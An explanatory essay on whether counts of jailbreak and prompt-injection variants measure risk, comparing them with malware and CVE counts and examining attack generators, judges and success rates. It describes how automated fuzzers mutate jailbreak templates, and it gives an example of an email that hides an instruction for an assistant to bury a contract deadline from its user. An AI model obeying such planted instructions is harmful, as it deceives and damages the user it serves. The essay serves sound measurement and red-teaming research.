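# Does the number of known variants of an attack tell us anything about its risk?

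## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by attacking them. They write inputs that might get a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, record which ones work, and publish the results, often with a total near the top. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public attack contests, reported 62,000 successful attacks across 22 models after a month-long public contest in spring 2025. Automated tools that write the attacks themselves now produce totals in the thousands too.

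Someone who reads "62,000 successful breaks" could conclude that the models are easy to break, that people break them all the time, or that the breaks cause great harm. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. Gray Swan also reported that contestants made 1.8 million attempts, so about 3.4% of them worked. That rate comes from people competing for $171,800 in prizes, who may not resemble the people who attack models for other reasons.

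### Safeguards and two ways around them

A model's safeguards are the measures its developer takes to keep harmful requests from getting harmful answers. The developer first trains the model to refuse such requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, and notes that trained models remain vulnerable. Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that try to detect dangerous uses and block them. They also restrict who gets access and look for misuse afterwards. Developers layer these safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

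The layers matter when counting attacks because a tester may have attacked only one of them. For Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken*, researchers at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks tested three models and one content filter separately, which they acknowledged is different from testing a complete product. An attack that gets past a bare model may still fail against the product built around it.

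A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Most jailbreaks work on some requests and fail on others. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject area, which makes it much more significant than a jailbreak that gets a single answer.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also calls this agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One email, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of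 the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline.

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection. The defence also differs, as He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE*. A model facing a jailbreak only has to refuse, while a model facing an injection has to ignore the planted instruction and still finish the user's job using the rest of the same email or page. The difference also determines where to look for real attacks, since jailbreaks appear in users' conversations and injections appear in the material that models read.

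### A thousand variants of one idea

Suppose a child who wants to stay up late tells a parent, "Everyone in my *class* stays up until *nine* on *Fridays*." The italicized words fill three slots. If each slot has ten possible words, the child can make 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 different sentences.

The fixed wording with its slots is a template. Each finished sentence is a variant, counted separately even if it differs from another by a single word. The technique, which researchers also call a "strategy" or "primitive", is the way the sentence gets its effect. All thousand variants here share one technique, an appeal to what other families allow. A fourth slot with ten words would raise the total to 10,000 variants without adding a technique. If the child then claims that the other parent has already agreed, that adds only one variant, but it also adds a second technique.

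How much the thousand matters depends on the parent. One who has decided that other families' bedtimes are irrelevant has answered every variant at once. One who has forbidden only the exact sentence about the class, nine o'clock and Fridays has 999 still to come. A filter that reacts to surface wording resembles the second parent, and against such a filter a large number of working variants is a real finding. The content filter in Unit 42's tests passed 97 to 99 of every 100 reworded requests as harmless. (The researchers give no figure for the same requests in plain wording, so the rewording may not deserve all the credit.)

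He et al. warn that a developer who trains a model on thousands of rewordings of one strategy may fix a single weakness and leave the rest open. They compared two programs that write injections for this training. One program's injections succeeded 69% of the time and the other's 33%, but the more successful program produced the less robust model. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against that model and 27.5% of the time against the other. He et al. attribute only part of this gap to repetition, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that more successes mean more weaknesses found.

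Published totals mostly count variants. Dziemian and colleagues report 8,648 successful attacks from a contest with about 272,000 attempts. They removed duplicates only when exactly the same text had succeeded against the same model in the same scenario, so two texts that differ by a comma count as two successes, as does one text that worked on two models. They also sorted the attempts by technique into 27 strategies. Both numbers are correct, but for many purposes a reader would want a number between them, an effective number of distinct attacks, which gives less weight to variants that resemble one another.

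### Exploitability, prevalence and severity

Even a perfect count of distinct attacks would not measure risk, which has three parts. Exploitability is how likely an attack is to work against a given system and how much effort it takes. Prevalence is how often people use the attack in practice, relative to a stated population, such as all conversations with a chatbot in a given month. Severity is how much harm follows when the attack works.

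Three invented cases show how far these can come apart.

- A museum's chatbot has instructions not to write poems. Almost any polite rewording gets a poem out of it, and a student with a free evening and a simple program collects 40,000 rewordings that work. Exploitability is high. Nobody else bothers, and the harm is a poem.
- An old trick for making a chatbot swear circulates on forums in three versions, and people paste one of them into every fiftieth conversation. Prevalence is high. The developer fixed the problem long ago, so the trick almost never works, and it only ever produced swearing.
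- A specialist spends months finding one input that extracts real help with a biological weapon, about once in 100,000 tries, and tells only the developer. Severity is very high, while the attack is costly, unreliable and unused.

The variant counts are 40,000, three and one. The museum ranks first by this measure, and the student could move any of the other cases to the top by leaving the program running against it.

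For each of four forbidden questions, Unit 42's researchers generated 100 variants and tried them on three models that answer questions. The number that worked ranged from 1 to 90, depending on the model and the question. All of these results could be described as "100 attack variants", so that description is less informative than "90 of 100 worked", which gives the number of successes along with the number tried.

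Dziemian and colleagues state that their results are not real-world attack frequencies. Contestants could see the whole conversation leading up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An outside attacker would usually have to discover such details first.

People who work on software security have long separated these parts, though they draw the lines in slightly different places. OWASP, a foundation that ranks weaknesses in web applications, scored each type of weakness from 1 to 3 on exploitability, prevalence and detectability in its *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017). It then averaged the three scores and multiplied the result by a score for technical impact. Badly configured systems got 3 on all three, with an impact of 2, for a risk of 3 × 2 = 6. The formula does not include the number of different attacks anyone had written. "Prevalence" there means how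 common the weakness is across applications, not how often attackers use it, and OWASP cautioned that its score leaves out the likelihood of an attacker. A companion page, *Top 10 2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017), adds that even a severe weakness may pose little risk if nobody is in a position to attack it. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the manual for a widely used scoring system for software flaws, likewise states in a heading that the base score measures severity, not risk.

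"Severity" also has to be defined carefully. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that adds up four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. The last two have more to do with exploitability as defined here. None of the four measures the number of variants. The closest is the breadth score, which counts the tasks one technique unlocks, not the ways it can be worded.

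### Generators, judges and success rates

A generator is a program that writes attack variants, tries them on a model and keeps those that work. Software testers call this a fuzzer. Some generators shuffle and insert words more or less at random. Others are language models trained for the job, like the one in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The mutation rate is the number of new variants that appear per unit of time or per step of the generator. Renting more computers raises the daily rate, so a high daily rate may reflect the tester's budget more than any weakness in the model.

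The judge is the program or person that decides whether an attempted attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, which might be an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks the developer's policy. Judges can disagree widely. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models and passed every apparent success to a panel of five other models. A success counted only if at least four of the five agreed that the answer was harmful. The panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes, depending on the target and the method of attack.

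The attack success rate is either the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes or the share of targets on which it counts at least one success. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. The rates differ because contestants could try many times in each scenario, so any per-target rate should be reported with the attempt budget, which is the number of tries allowed per target. OpenAI reports both kinds of rate on one page. Its generator found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the generator's direct injections. The models and the attacks differ between those figures, so the drop from 84% to 0.05% does not measure the improvement.

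Leaving out the denominator altogether is worse, because it can make the weaker of two models look equal or even slightly better. Franco confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,282 from the newer Claude Fable 5.1, but the first total came from about 67,000 attempts and the second from 15,652. Most of the extra attempts on Opus 4.8 used fixed disguises that almost never worked. On the two methods tried equally often on both models, the counts were 902 for Opus 4.8 and 1,282 for Fable 5.1. The newer model did clearly worse, though the two faced different attacking models, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable.

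### An invented report

Suppose a security company runs a generator against one chatbot. The generator tries 100,000 candidates, the company's own judge flags 3,000 of them as successes, and the company announces 3,000 working jailbreaks.

The attack success rate in this invented report is 3,000 / 100,000, or 3% per attempt, if the judge is right. A stricter panel would confirm between 465 and 2,814 of the 3,000 successes, based on the lowest and highest survival rates that Franco found. Three templates like the child's bedtime sentence could produce all 3,000. The successes might be answers to 3,000 different harmful requests or to the same request 3,000 times. The company could settle most of this by sorting the successes in its own logs and having someone read the answers, but it couldn't learn from those logs whether anyone else has ever used one of these jailbreaks.

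## What malware and software vulnerability counts showed

Security companies published enormous totals long before anyone counted jailbreaks. The counts of new malware files and published software flaws go back far enough to compare with other evidence of harm.

### How one program becomes millions of files

Malware is software written to do harm, and antivirus companies have often counted each different file separately. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, Li, Roundy and colleagues treat two files as different if their hashes differ. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash.

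An attacker can therefore make a new file without writing a new program. A tool called a packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a short piece of code that restores the original when the file runs. Similarly, in a simple cipher, shifting each letter of CAT forward by one gives DBU, and shifting by two gives ECV. Anyone who knows the shift can recover CAT from any of its 25 possible encodings. Real encryption has vastly more keys. Polymorphic malware is encoded differently in each copy, so it can look new on every computer it reaches.

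Using data from volunteers who ran Norton antivirus software, Li et al. found that 75% of known malware files appeared on only one computer in 2012. By 2015, the share was 86%. eWEEK reported that Webroot, another antivirus company, saw the same pattern while the amount of malware reaching its users was levelling off.

The files came from a much smaller number of malware families, groups of files that share an origin. Among 800 families, 31% spread only as files that appeared on a single computer, and these families supplied over 80% of all such malware files. Another 60% never spread as single-computer files. They contributed fewer files but many of the detections, because each file turned up on many computers. Ranking families by number of files would therefore put many of the wrong ones at the top.

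### Symantec's totals and the October 2016 jump

Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2016) reported more than 430 million new pieces of malware in 2015, up 36% from the year before. The 2017 edition switched to counting only files first seen in a given year, which gives 355 million for 2015 and 357 million for 2016. The old method gives 431 million and 401 million. Depending on the method, new malware rose by 0.5% or fell by 7% in 2016.

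Other figures in the 2017 report changed much more. One email in 131 carried malware in 2016, up from one in 220 the year before. Ransomware detections rose by 36%, and the average ransom demand rose from $294 to $1,077. Email scams in which criminals impersonate a business contact had cost victims more than $3 billion over three years, but they need no malware and so add nothing to the total. Symantec warned against reading the flat total as good news. The total mostly covers programs installed at the end of an attack, so an attack that a filter stops at the email stage may never add a file to it.

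According to SecurityWeek's *Kovter Trojan Fuels Spike in New Malware Variants*, Symantec counted 45.4 million new variants in August 2016, 50.1 million in September and 96.1 million in October, and attributed the October increase to a single family called Kovter. Kovter was mainly a tool for advertising fraud, although it had gained ransomware functions that April. Also in October, attackers used a network of hijacked household devices called Mirai to knock Spotify, Twitter and PayPal offline for many users, and another group used malware called Odinaff against banks. Symantec did not attribute the increase to either, so someone following only the monthly total would have missed both.

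The attribution to Kovter isn't entirely certain, because the 2017 report attributes the rise in late 2016 mainly to Necurs, a network of hijacked computers that sent out emails with ransomware downloaders attached. The two explanations may overlap, since Kovter often arrived through similar downloaders. Symantec studied 146 Necurs email campaigns and found an average of 525 different malware files in each. Those roughly 77,000 files are a tiny fraction of the 46 million increase, so most of the new files must have come from other sources or from campaigns outside the study. Still, one campaign can add hundreds of files to a count. On 24 November 2016, five Necurs campaigns sent more than 2.3 million emails, and at the average rate each campaign would have added 525 variants.

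### Why blocking raises the count

Attackers re-encode their programs for several reasons, including to make them harder to analyse and trace. The first reason Li and colleagues give is that defenders can block one common file far more easily than many different files that do the same thing.

As a made-up example, suppose an attacker wants to reach 1,000 computers. If nobody blocks anything, one file is enough. If an antivirus company blocks each file once it has appeared on ten computers, the attacker needs 100 files. If the company instead blocks each file after five computers, the attacker needs 200 files for the same attack. An attacker who went after 2,000 computers under the ten-computer rule would also need 200. The mutation rate doubles in both cases, so we can't tell from the count alone whether there were more attacks or faster blocking.

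The count can also fall while attacks continue. If antivirus software unpacks a file before checking it, a new encoding helps the attacker much less. Symantec suggested that its 2016 total was flat partly because polymorphic malware had declined and partly because attackers increasingly used tools already installed on the victim's computer.

Anyone running a jailbreak generator has the same incentive. Suppose that, in the invented report of 3,000 working jailbreaks, the chatbot's developer had blocked each exact text as soon as it appeared. The generator would have needed new wording to keep succeeding, so the count of distinct texts would have grown partly because of the developer's prompt blocking.

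The malware figures did strongly support the conclusion that blocking exact files cannot protect most victims. If a file appears on only one computer, a block based on that appearance comes too late. File counts can also approximate a malware family's prevalence if each victim gets a separate file. One exception is the Neshuta family, which infects a computer's existing programs and so produces many unique files per computer.

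### Published flaws and exploited flaws

Software flaws are a fairer test because the people who catalogue them try to count each flaw once. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly reported flaw its own ID. A fuzzer may crash a program thousands of times by triggering one flaw, but that flaw should get only one ID.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly totals that add up to 47,801 entries for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to 5 December. Checking whether exploitation also grew requires a list of flaws that attackers have used, and the best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) reports that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025. That is about 0.5% of the number published that year. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV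 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November 2026, against 224 by the same point in 2025.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on software, keeps a longer list. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 additions in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in that time, down from 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found a steeper rise in exploitation, from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026.

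| Source for exploited flaws | Periods compared | Growth in exploited flaws | Growth in published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's list, from KBY Technologies | January to November, 2026 against 2025 | 45% | 150% |
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against second half of 2025 | 10% | 45% |
| Google, from Woollacott | Monthly average, January to August 2026 against all of 2025 | 71% | 79% |

(The growth in published flaws comes from Epoch AI's monthly totals, except in the VulnCheck row, where it is VulnCheck's own figure.)

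On the first two lists, exploitation grew less than a third as fast as publication. In Google's figures, the two grew at almost the same rate, which is the best evidence here that the CVE total tracks attacks. Google's numbers are small, about 144 flaws in eight months of 2026, so a few busy months could make a large difference, but they are still a reason not to dismiss the total.

The lists also differ on which flaws attackers have used. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable decoy computers and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. OpenEMR, a medical records program, had more than 100 flaws published in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers used eight OpenEMR flaws against VulnCheck's decoys, including two published earlier in the year, and that none of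 the program's flaws was on CISA's list.

Attackers may start using a flaw months or years after its publication, which further complicates the comparison. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, found that about a third of the flaws on CISA's list for 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. Dividing one year's exploited flaws by the same year's published flaws therefore includes older flaws in the first count but not the second. VulnCheck avoids this problem by also counting flaws that attackers used within 31 days of publication. There were about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to its figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published flaws grew.

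That evidence stops in June, before the largest increase. In mid-November, *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws for the year and still put the exploited share at about 1.4%, or about 1,400 flaws. If VulnCheck calculated the share as before, attackers began exploiting some 900 more flaws in the four and a half months after June, compared with 495 in the six months before. On that reading, the share held steady as the total grew, so the total has recently been a rather good guide to the growth of exploitation.

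### What AI discovery did to the total

*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) attributes most of the unexpected growth up to April 2026 to two organisations that assign CVE numbers, so AI wasn't the main cause. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published 4,313 entries in those four months, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it gave CVE numbers to flaws it had already announced under its own numbering. VulnCheck's entries rose from 26 to 837. Much of this growth came from better record-keeping for flaws that already existed.

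The larger rise came afterwards, from 5,649 entries in April to 17,223 in November. Epoch AI notes that a large jump coincided with Anthropic's announcement on 7 April of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws on its own. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the year's growth to searches with AI. VulnCheck credited Anthropic itself with only 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. The rest of the AI discoveries came from many other researchers and companies.

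In February, FIRST, the organisation behind the CVSS severity scores, predicted about 59,000 CVE entries for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). At November's pace, the total will pass the top of that range before the year ends.

Most of these flaws are not new. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) describes AI tools searching decades of old code in widely used products. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed about 100 flaws before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. But attackers had used only three of the September flaws when Dontje wrote. Dontje expects the numbers to fall once the backlog is gone and developers check new code with AI before releasing it.

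Flaws exist before anyone finds them, so the CVE total can rise while software gets safer, as long as people install the fixes. But publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, and Dontje warns that AI helps them work out a flaw from its fix. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November, and within 24 hours attackers were using five of them against its decoys. More generally, the median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

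Attackers seem to use flaws found by AI about as often as other flaws. VulnCheck had identified 1,061 AI-found flaws by mid-2026 and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the rate could easily shift, and many of the flaws had been public for only a short time.

### Which counts help predict attacks

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS. For each published flaw it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days, as 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* explains. This makes it possible to say when a total should matter. The expected number of exploited flaws is

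expected number exploited = number of flaws × average probability of exploitation.

If 10,000 hypothetical flaws each have a 0.1% chance of being exploited, the expected number exploited is 10. Twenty flaws with a 50% chance each give the same result. The number of known flaws is a good guide to exploitation as long as the average probability stays about the same, but a poor one when a new source adds thousands of entries that attackers have little use for. Gamblin expected GitHub to be such a source. He forecast that it would add 7,773 more entries between May and December, and that only 47 of them (0.6%) would be on CISA's list or have an EPSS score above 10%.

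EPSS uses counts and similar signals, including whether anyone has published code that exploits a flaw. Such code is informative because it saves attackers work and shows that the flaw can be exploited in practice. The first working example provides most of that information. A tenth program that does the same thing saves an attacker very little, though it may indicate wider interest.

Counting such programs has also become less reliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups in the first seven and a half months of 2026, compared with just over 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI now commonly appear after a prominent flaw becomes public. The researchers' most common reason for rejecting a GitHub project was that it contained no exploit code. The number of projects that mention a flaw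 may therefore largely measure publicity, while a single exploit that someone has run successfully is evidence that the flaw can be exploited.

Counts of observed attacks also need careful interpretation. VulnCheck's OpenEMR decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days from only 12 internet addresses. That many attacks shows that somebody was persistent, but the number of addresses is a better, though still rough, guide to how many attackers there were.

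## How automated tools produce variants and inflate the total

The CVE list is meant to count each software flaw once, however many crashes it causes. But a jailbreak total often comes straight from the generator's log, so its size depends heavily on how someone set up the generator and how often the judge was wrong.

### The generator loop

GPTFuzzer (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) attacked models that are long out of date, but later generators still use its basic loop.

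1. The program picks a seed from a pool of templates. At the start, the pool held 77 templates that people had written and shared online, each with a slot for a harmful request.
2. ChatGPT changes the seed. It writes a new template in a similar style, merges two templates, adds text at the front, shortens the template or rephrases it.
3. The program puts a harmful request in the slot and sends the result to the target model.
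4. A judge reads the answer. Yu et al. used a small language model that they had trained on answers they labelled by hand.
5. If the judge calls the answer a success, the new template joins the pool and can become a seed itself. Otherwise the program throws it away.

In one experiment, Yu et al. allowed 50,000 queries and tried each new template on 100 requests. The program could therefore keep at most 500 new templates, however weak the target. It kept every template that the judge marked as successful on at least one request. The best template worked on 60% of the requests, but it added one entry to the pool, the same as a template that worked only once.

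GPTFuzzer's results also depended heavily on the seed templates it started from. Yu et al. took 46 requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, had refused under all 77 human-written templates, and allowed up to 500 queries for each. GPTFuzzer got answers to all 46 when it started from the five best human templates, averaging about 22 queries each. When it started from templates that had never worked on this model, it got answers to 21 and averaged 359 queries.

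### What counts as one jailbreak

Before running the generator, Yu et al. tried all 77 human-written templates with all 100 requests on three models. This made 7,700 trials per model, and the results can give three different totals.

| Target | Pairs of template and request that worked | Templates that worked at least once | Requests answered at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5,707 | 76 | 100 |
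| ChatGPT | 2,238 | 74 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 96 | 30 | 54 |

(The first column is the average number of successful templates per request, multiplied by 100 requests.)

A press release could report any of these figures as the number of jailbreaks found. The first column has the largest numbers and is also the most informative here, because it shows that Vicuna was much easier to break than ChatGPT, while the other two columns make them look almost the same. The comparison works only because all three models faced the same 7,700 trials.

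### How the settings fix the total

The invented report described 100,000 trials and 3,000 flagged successes. Suppose that the company used 50 seeds, made 20 changes to each and tried every resulting template on 100 requests:

50 × 20 × 100 = 100,000 trials, and 3% of 100,000 is 3,000.

With 100 seeds there would be 200,000 trials and, if the judge still flagged 3%, 6,000 successes. Making 40 changes to each seed, using 200 requests, or running the generator for twice as long would have the same effect. The chatbot would be no weaker in any of these cases.

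The company could also count templates instead of pairs. This version of the invented report has only 50 × 20 = 1,000 templates. The 3,000 flags could come from 30 templates that work on every request, or from all 1,000 templates working on three requests each. A rule that keeps only templates that work on at least ten requests would keep all 30 in the first case and none in the second.

When a tool reuses successful variants as seeds, doubling one setting can far more than double the total. For example, if a generator makes ten altered copies of every variant in its pool each round, and a judge passes two of each ten, the pool triples each round. One seed then becomes 3⁷ = 2,187 variants after seven rounds. If the generator makes 20 copies and the judge passes four, the pool grows fivefold each round and reaches 5⁷ = 78,125.

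The stopping rule can even make a weak model look strong. *TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an improved version of GPTFuzzer, also called TurboFuzzLLM, and compares the two tools on the same 200 requests, with a limit of 4,000 queries. Against GPT-4o, GPTFuzzer found 8 working templates and TurboFuzzLLM found 38. Against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found 8 and 12, although both got answers to every request. A run could end once the model had answered all 200 requests. TurboFuzzLLM reached that point after about 570 queries on GPT-3.5 Turbo but used nearly all 4,000 on GPT-4o, so it found fewer templates against the model that was easier to break.

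Goel et al. also switched off parts of TurboFuzzLLM one at a time, still attacking GPT-4o with the same query limit. The number of working templates fell from 38 to 5 without the rule for giving up early on templates that seemed useless. It rose to 43 without the warm-up stage that tries the original templates first, even though the share of requests on which the attack succeeded fell from 98% to 93%. So the count depended heavily on the tool's setup, and the most successful version didn't produce the most templates.

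Mutation rates per step are hard to compare because attack developers define "step" differently. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that one attack's developers used the term for a round of optimisation, while another's used it for a query to the target. To compare attacks, Chu et al. defined a step as one modification of the prompt and capped most attacks at 50 steps per request.

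### A million combinations of one idea

Suppose the child who wants to stay up late has one argument, that everyone else in the class does, and 20 optional phrases such as "please", "honestly" and "by the way". The child can include or leave out each phrase, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 and so on, 20 times over:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sentences.

A 21st phrase would bring the total to about 2.1 million, but the child would still have only one argument.

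Adding more kinds of change can make a jailbreaking tool more effective. When Goel et al. removed the five kinds they had added to those in GPTFuzzer, the share of requests for which TurboFuzzLLM found a working jailbreak fell from 98% to 54%. More combinations give a tool more candidates to try, but the number of combinations does not measure how many attacks work.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 short descriptions of jailbreak techniques, which other researchers had collected from the internet. An instruction that combines one request with two of the descriptions can take more than 8 trillion forms:

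50,000 × 13,000 × 13,000 ≈ 8.45 trillion.

(This counts each order of the same two descriptions as a different instruction. If order doesn't matter, the figure is about 4 trillion.) Zymet et al. ran trials in batches of 10,000, and each batch took 10 to 12 hours. At that speed, trying every combination would take about a million years.

They also compared three ways of choosing which combinations to try. One chose at random, and the other two used a small program that learned during the run which combinations tended to work. A setting controlled how strongly the program favoured those combinations. The attacking model, target, judge and number of trials stayed the same. These are the results against Llama-3-70B, using one technique description at a time.

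| How the generator chose | Flagged successes in 10,000 trials | Different harmful requests among them |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 |
| Learning, with wide exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 |
| Learning, with a strong preference for what had worked | 4,500 | 1,052 |

Changing the setting almost tripled the number of successes but reduced the number of different requests by a fifth. A developer who wants to know which harmful requests the model will answer would learn more from the random run, which had 1,552 successes. The run with 4,500 successes shows that someone who knows the model's weaknesses can break it in almost half of all trials, which the developer could not have learned from the random run alone.

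### Generators that learn

The program in that experiment learned only which ingredients to combine. Other recent generators use reinforcement learning to train the attacking model itself. The model tries things, and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example. OpenAI trained it against several defending models that were learning at the same time, with about as much computing power as it uses for the equivalent training of its main models.

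GPT-Red can test an attack on the defender, read the result, revise the attack and test it again before submitting the final version. It can also write code that fills in templates or combines several strategies. OpenAI discards the intermediate tests and scores only the final attack, so one entry in its results may represent many attempts. A company that counted every successful test would get a larger total from the same run.

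*Red-TTT* (2026) argues that most earlier attackers stop learning once they start on a particular request, so their success depends almost entirely on how many attempts they can make. Its own attacker keeps training after each batch of attempts. If this works well, later attempts will succeed more often, and doubling the running time will more than double the number of successes.

Training an attacker model to succeed does not guarantee that its attacks will be varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the best trained attackers' successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the same model before training. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) still uses the old loop, applying it to the normally hidden formatting that marks which parts of a conversation came from the user and which from the developer.

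### How many of the 3,000 are real

Everything so far has taken the judge's word for what succeeded. Suppose that the judge in the invented report passes 2% of failures and misses 20% of successes. Let T be the number of attempts that really worked. The judge flags 80% of those, plus 2% of the remaining 100,000 − T:

3,000 = 0.80 × T + 0.02 × (100,000 − T)

3,000 = 2,000 + 0.78 × T

T = 1,000 / 0.78 ≈ 1,280

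About 1,280 attempts worked. The judge flagged about 1,030 of them and missed about 250. The other 1,970 flags, about two thirds of all flags, were false positives.

The general formula is

true success rate = (flagged rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − miss rate).

Epidemiologists use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges.

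A judge with a 2% false-pass rate is accurate enough when attacks often work, but not when they rarely do, because there are then so many failures for it to misjudge. The next table uses this judge and 100,000 trials.

| Attempts that really worked | Real successes flagged | Failures flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 24,000 | 1,400 | 6% |
| 1,280 | 1,030 | 1,970 | 66% |
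| 100 | 80 | 2,000 | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |

In the last row, the company could still have announced 2,000 working jailbreaks even though none had worked. Something similar has happened on a small scale. When OpenAI replayed a set of human-written injections against GPT-5.6, its automated grading recorded one success, but a person who read the result found it was a grading error.

The result depends heavily on the false-pass rate. Most failed jailbreaks get a short, plain refusal, which a decent judge will rarely mark as a success. If the judge in the invented report passed only 0.1% of failures, fewer than 100 of the 3,000 flags would be false and about 3,630 attempts would have worked, so the announced total would be too low. If the judge passed 2.9% of failures, only about 130 attempts would have worked.

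A small check of the judge can't show which of these is right. If the judge passed two of 100 known failures, the true rate at which it passes failures could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The formula also works badly with a poor judge, because the denominator gets close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that corrected estimates become much less reliable as that happens.

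### What studies of judges have found

In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu et al. tested their own judge on 1,540 answers. It flagged 94% of the successes and 2.7% of the failures as successes. From their figures, about 35% of the answers were successes, so about 95% of the judge's flags would have been correct. If 1% of the answers had been successes, the same error rates would make only 26% of its flags correct.

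Keeping any template that works at least once in 100 requests adds to the problem. If the judge's errors were independent, a template that never worked would still have a 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94% chance of joining the pool through at least one false pass. The real chance was probably lower, since a useless template mostly gets plain refusals, which are easier to judge correctly. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that attacks with many tries benefit because each try is another chance for a false pass.

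The judge in *ATTCK-R* (2026) did worse. Compared with human labels on 279 answers, it marked 9.6% of failures as successes and missed 14.8% of successes. With a 9.6% false-positive rate, a judge would count more than 9,500 of the 100,000 trials in the invented report as successes even if none had worked.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six widely used judging methods on the same human-labelled answers. One set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, of which 73 were labelled as successful attacks. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% of the answers correctly, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as successes were labelled that way. The best method, JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores them separately, wrongly counted 3.9% of failures as successes.

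Judges can also make a total much too small. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 human-labelled answers to test a classifier built to judge such answers and three small general-purpose language models. The classifier missed less than 3% of harmful answers, while the language models missed 35% to 94%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the language models, which may explain some of their misses.

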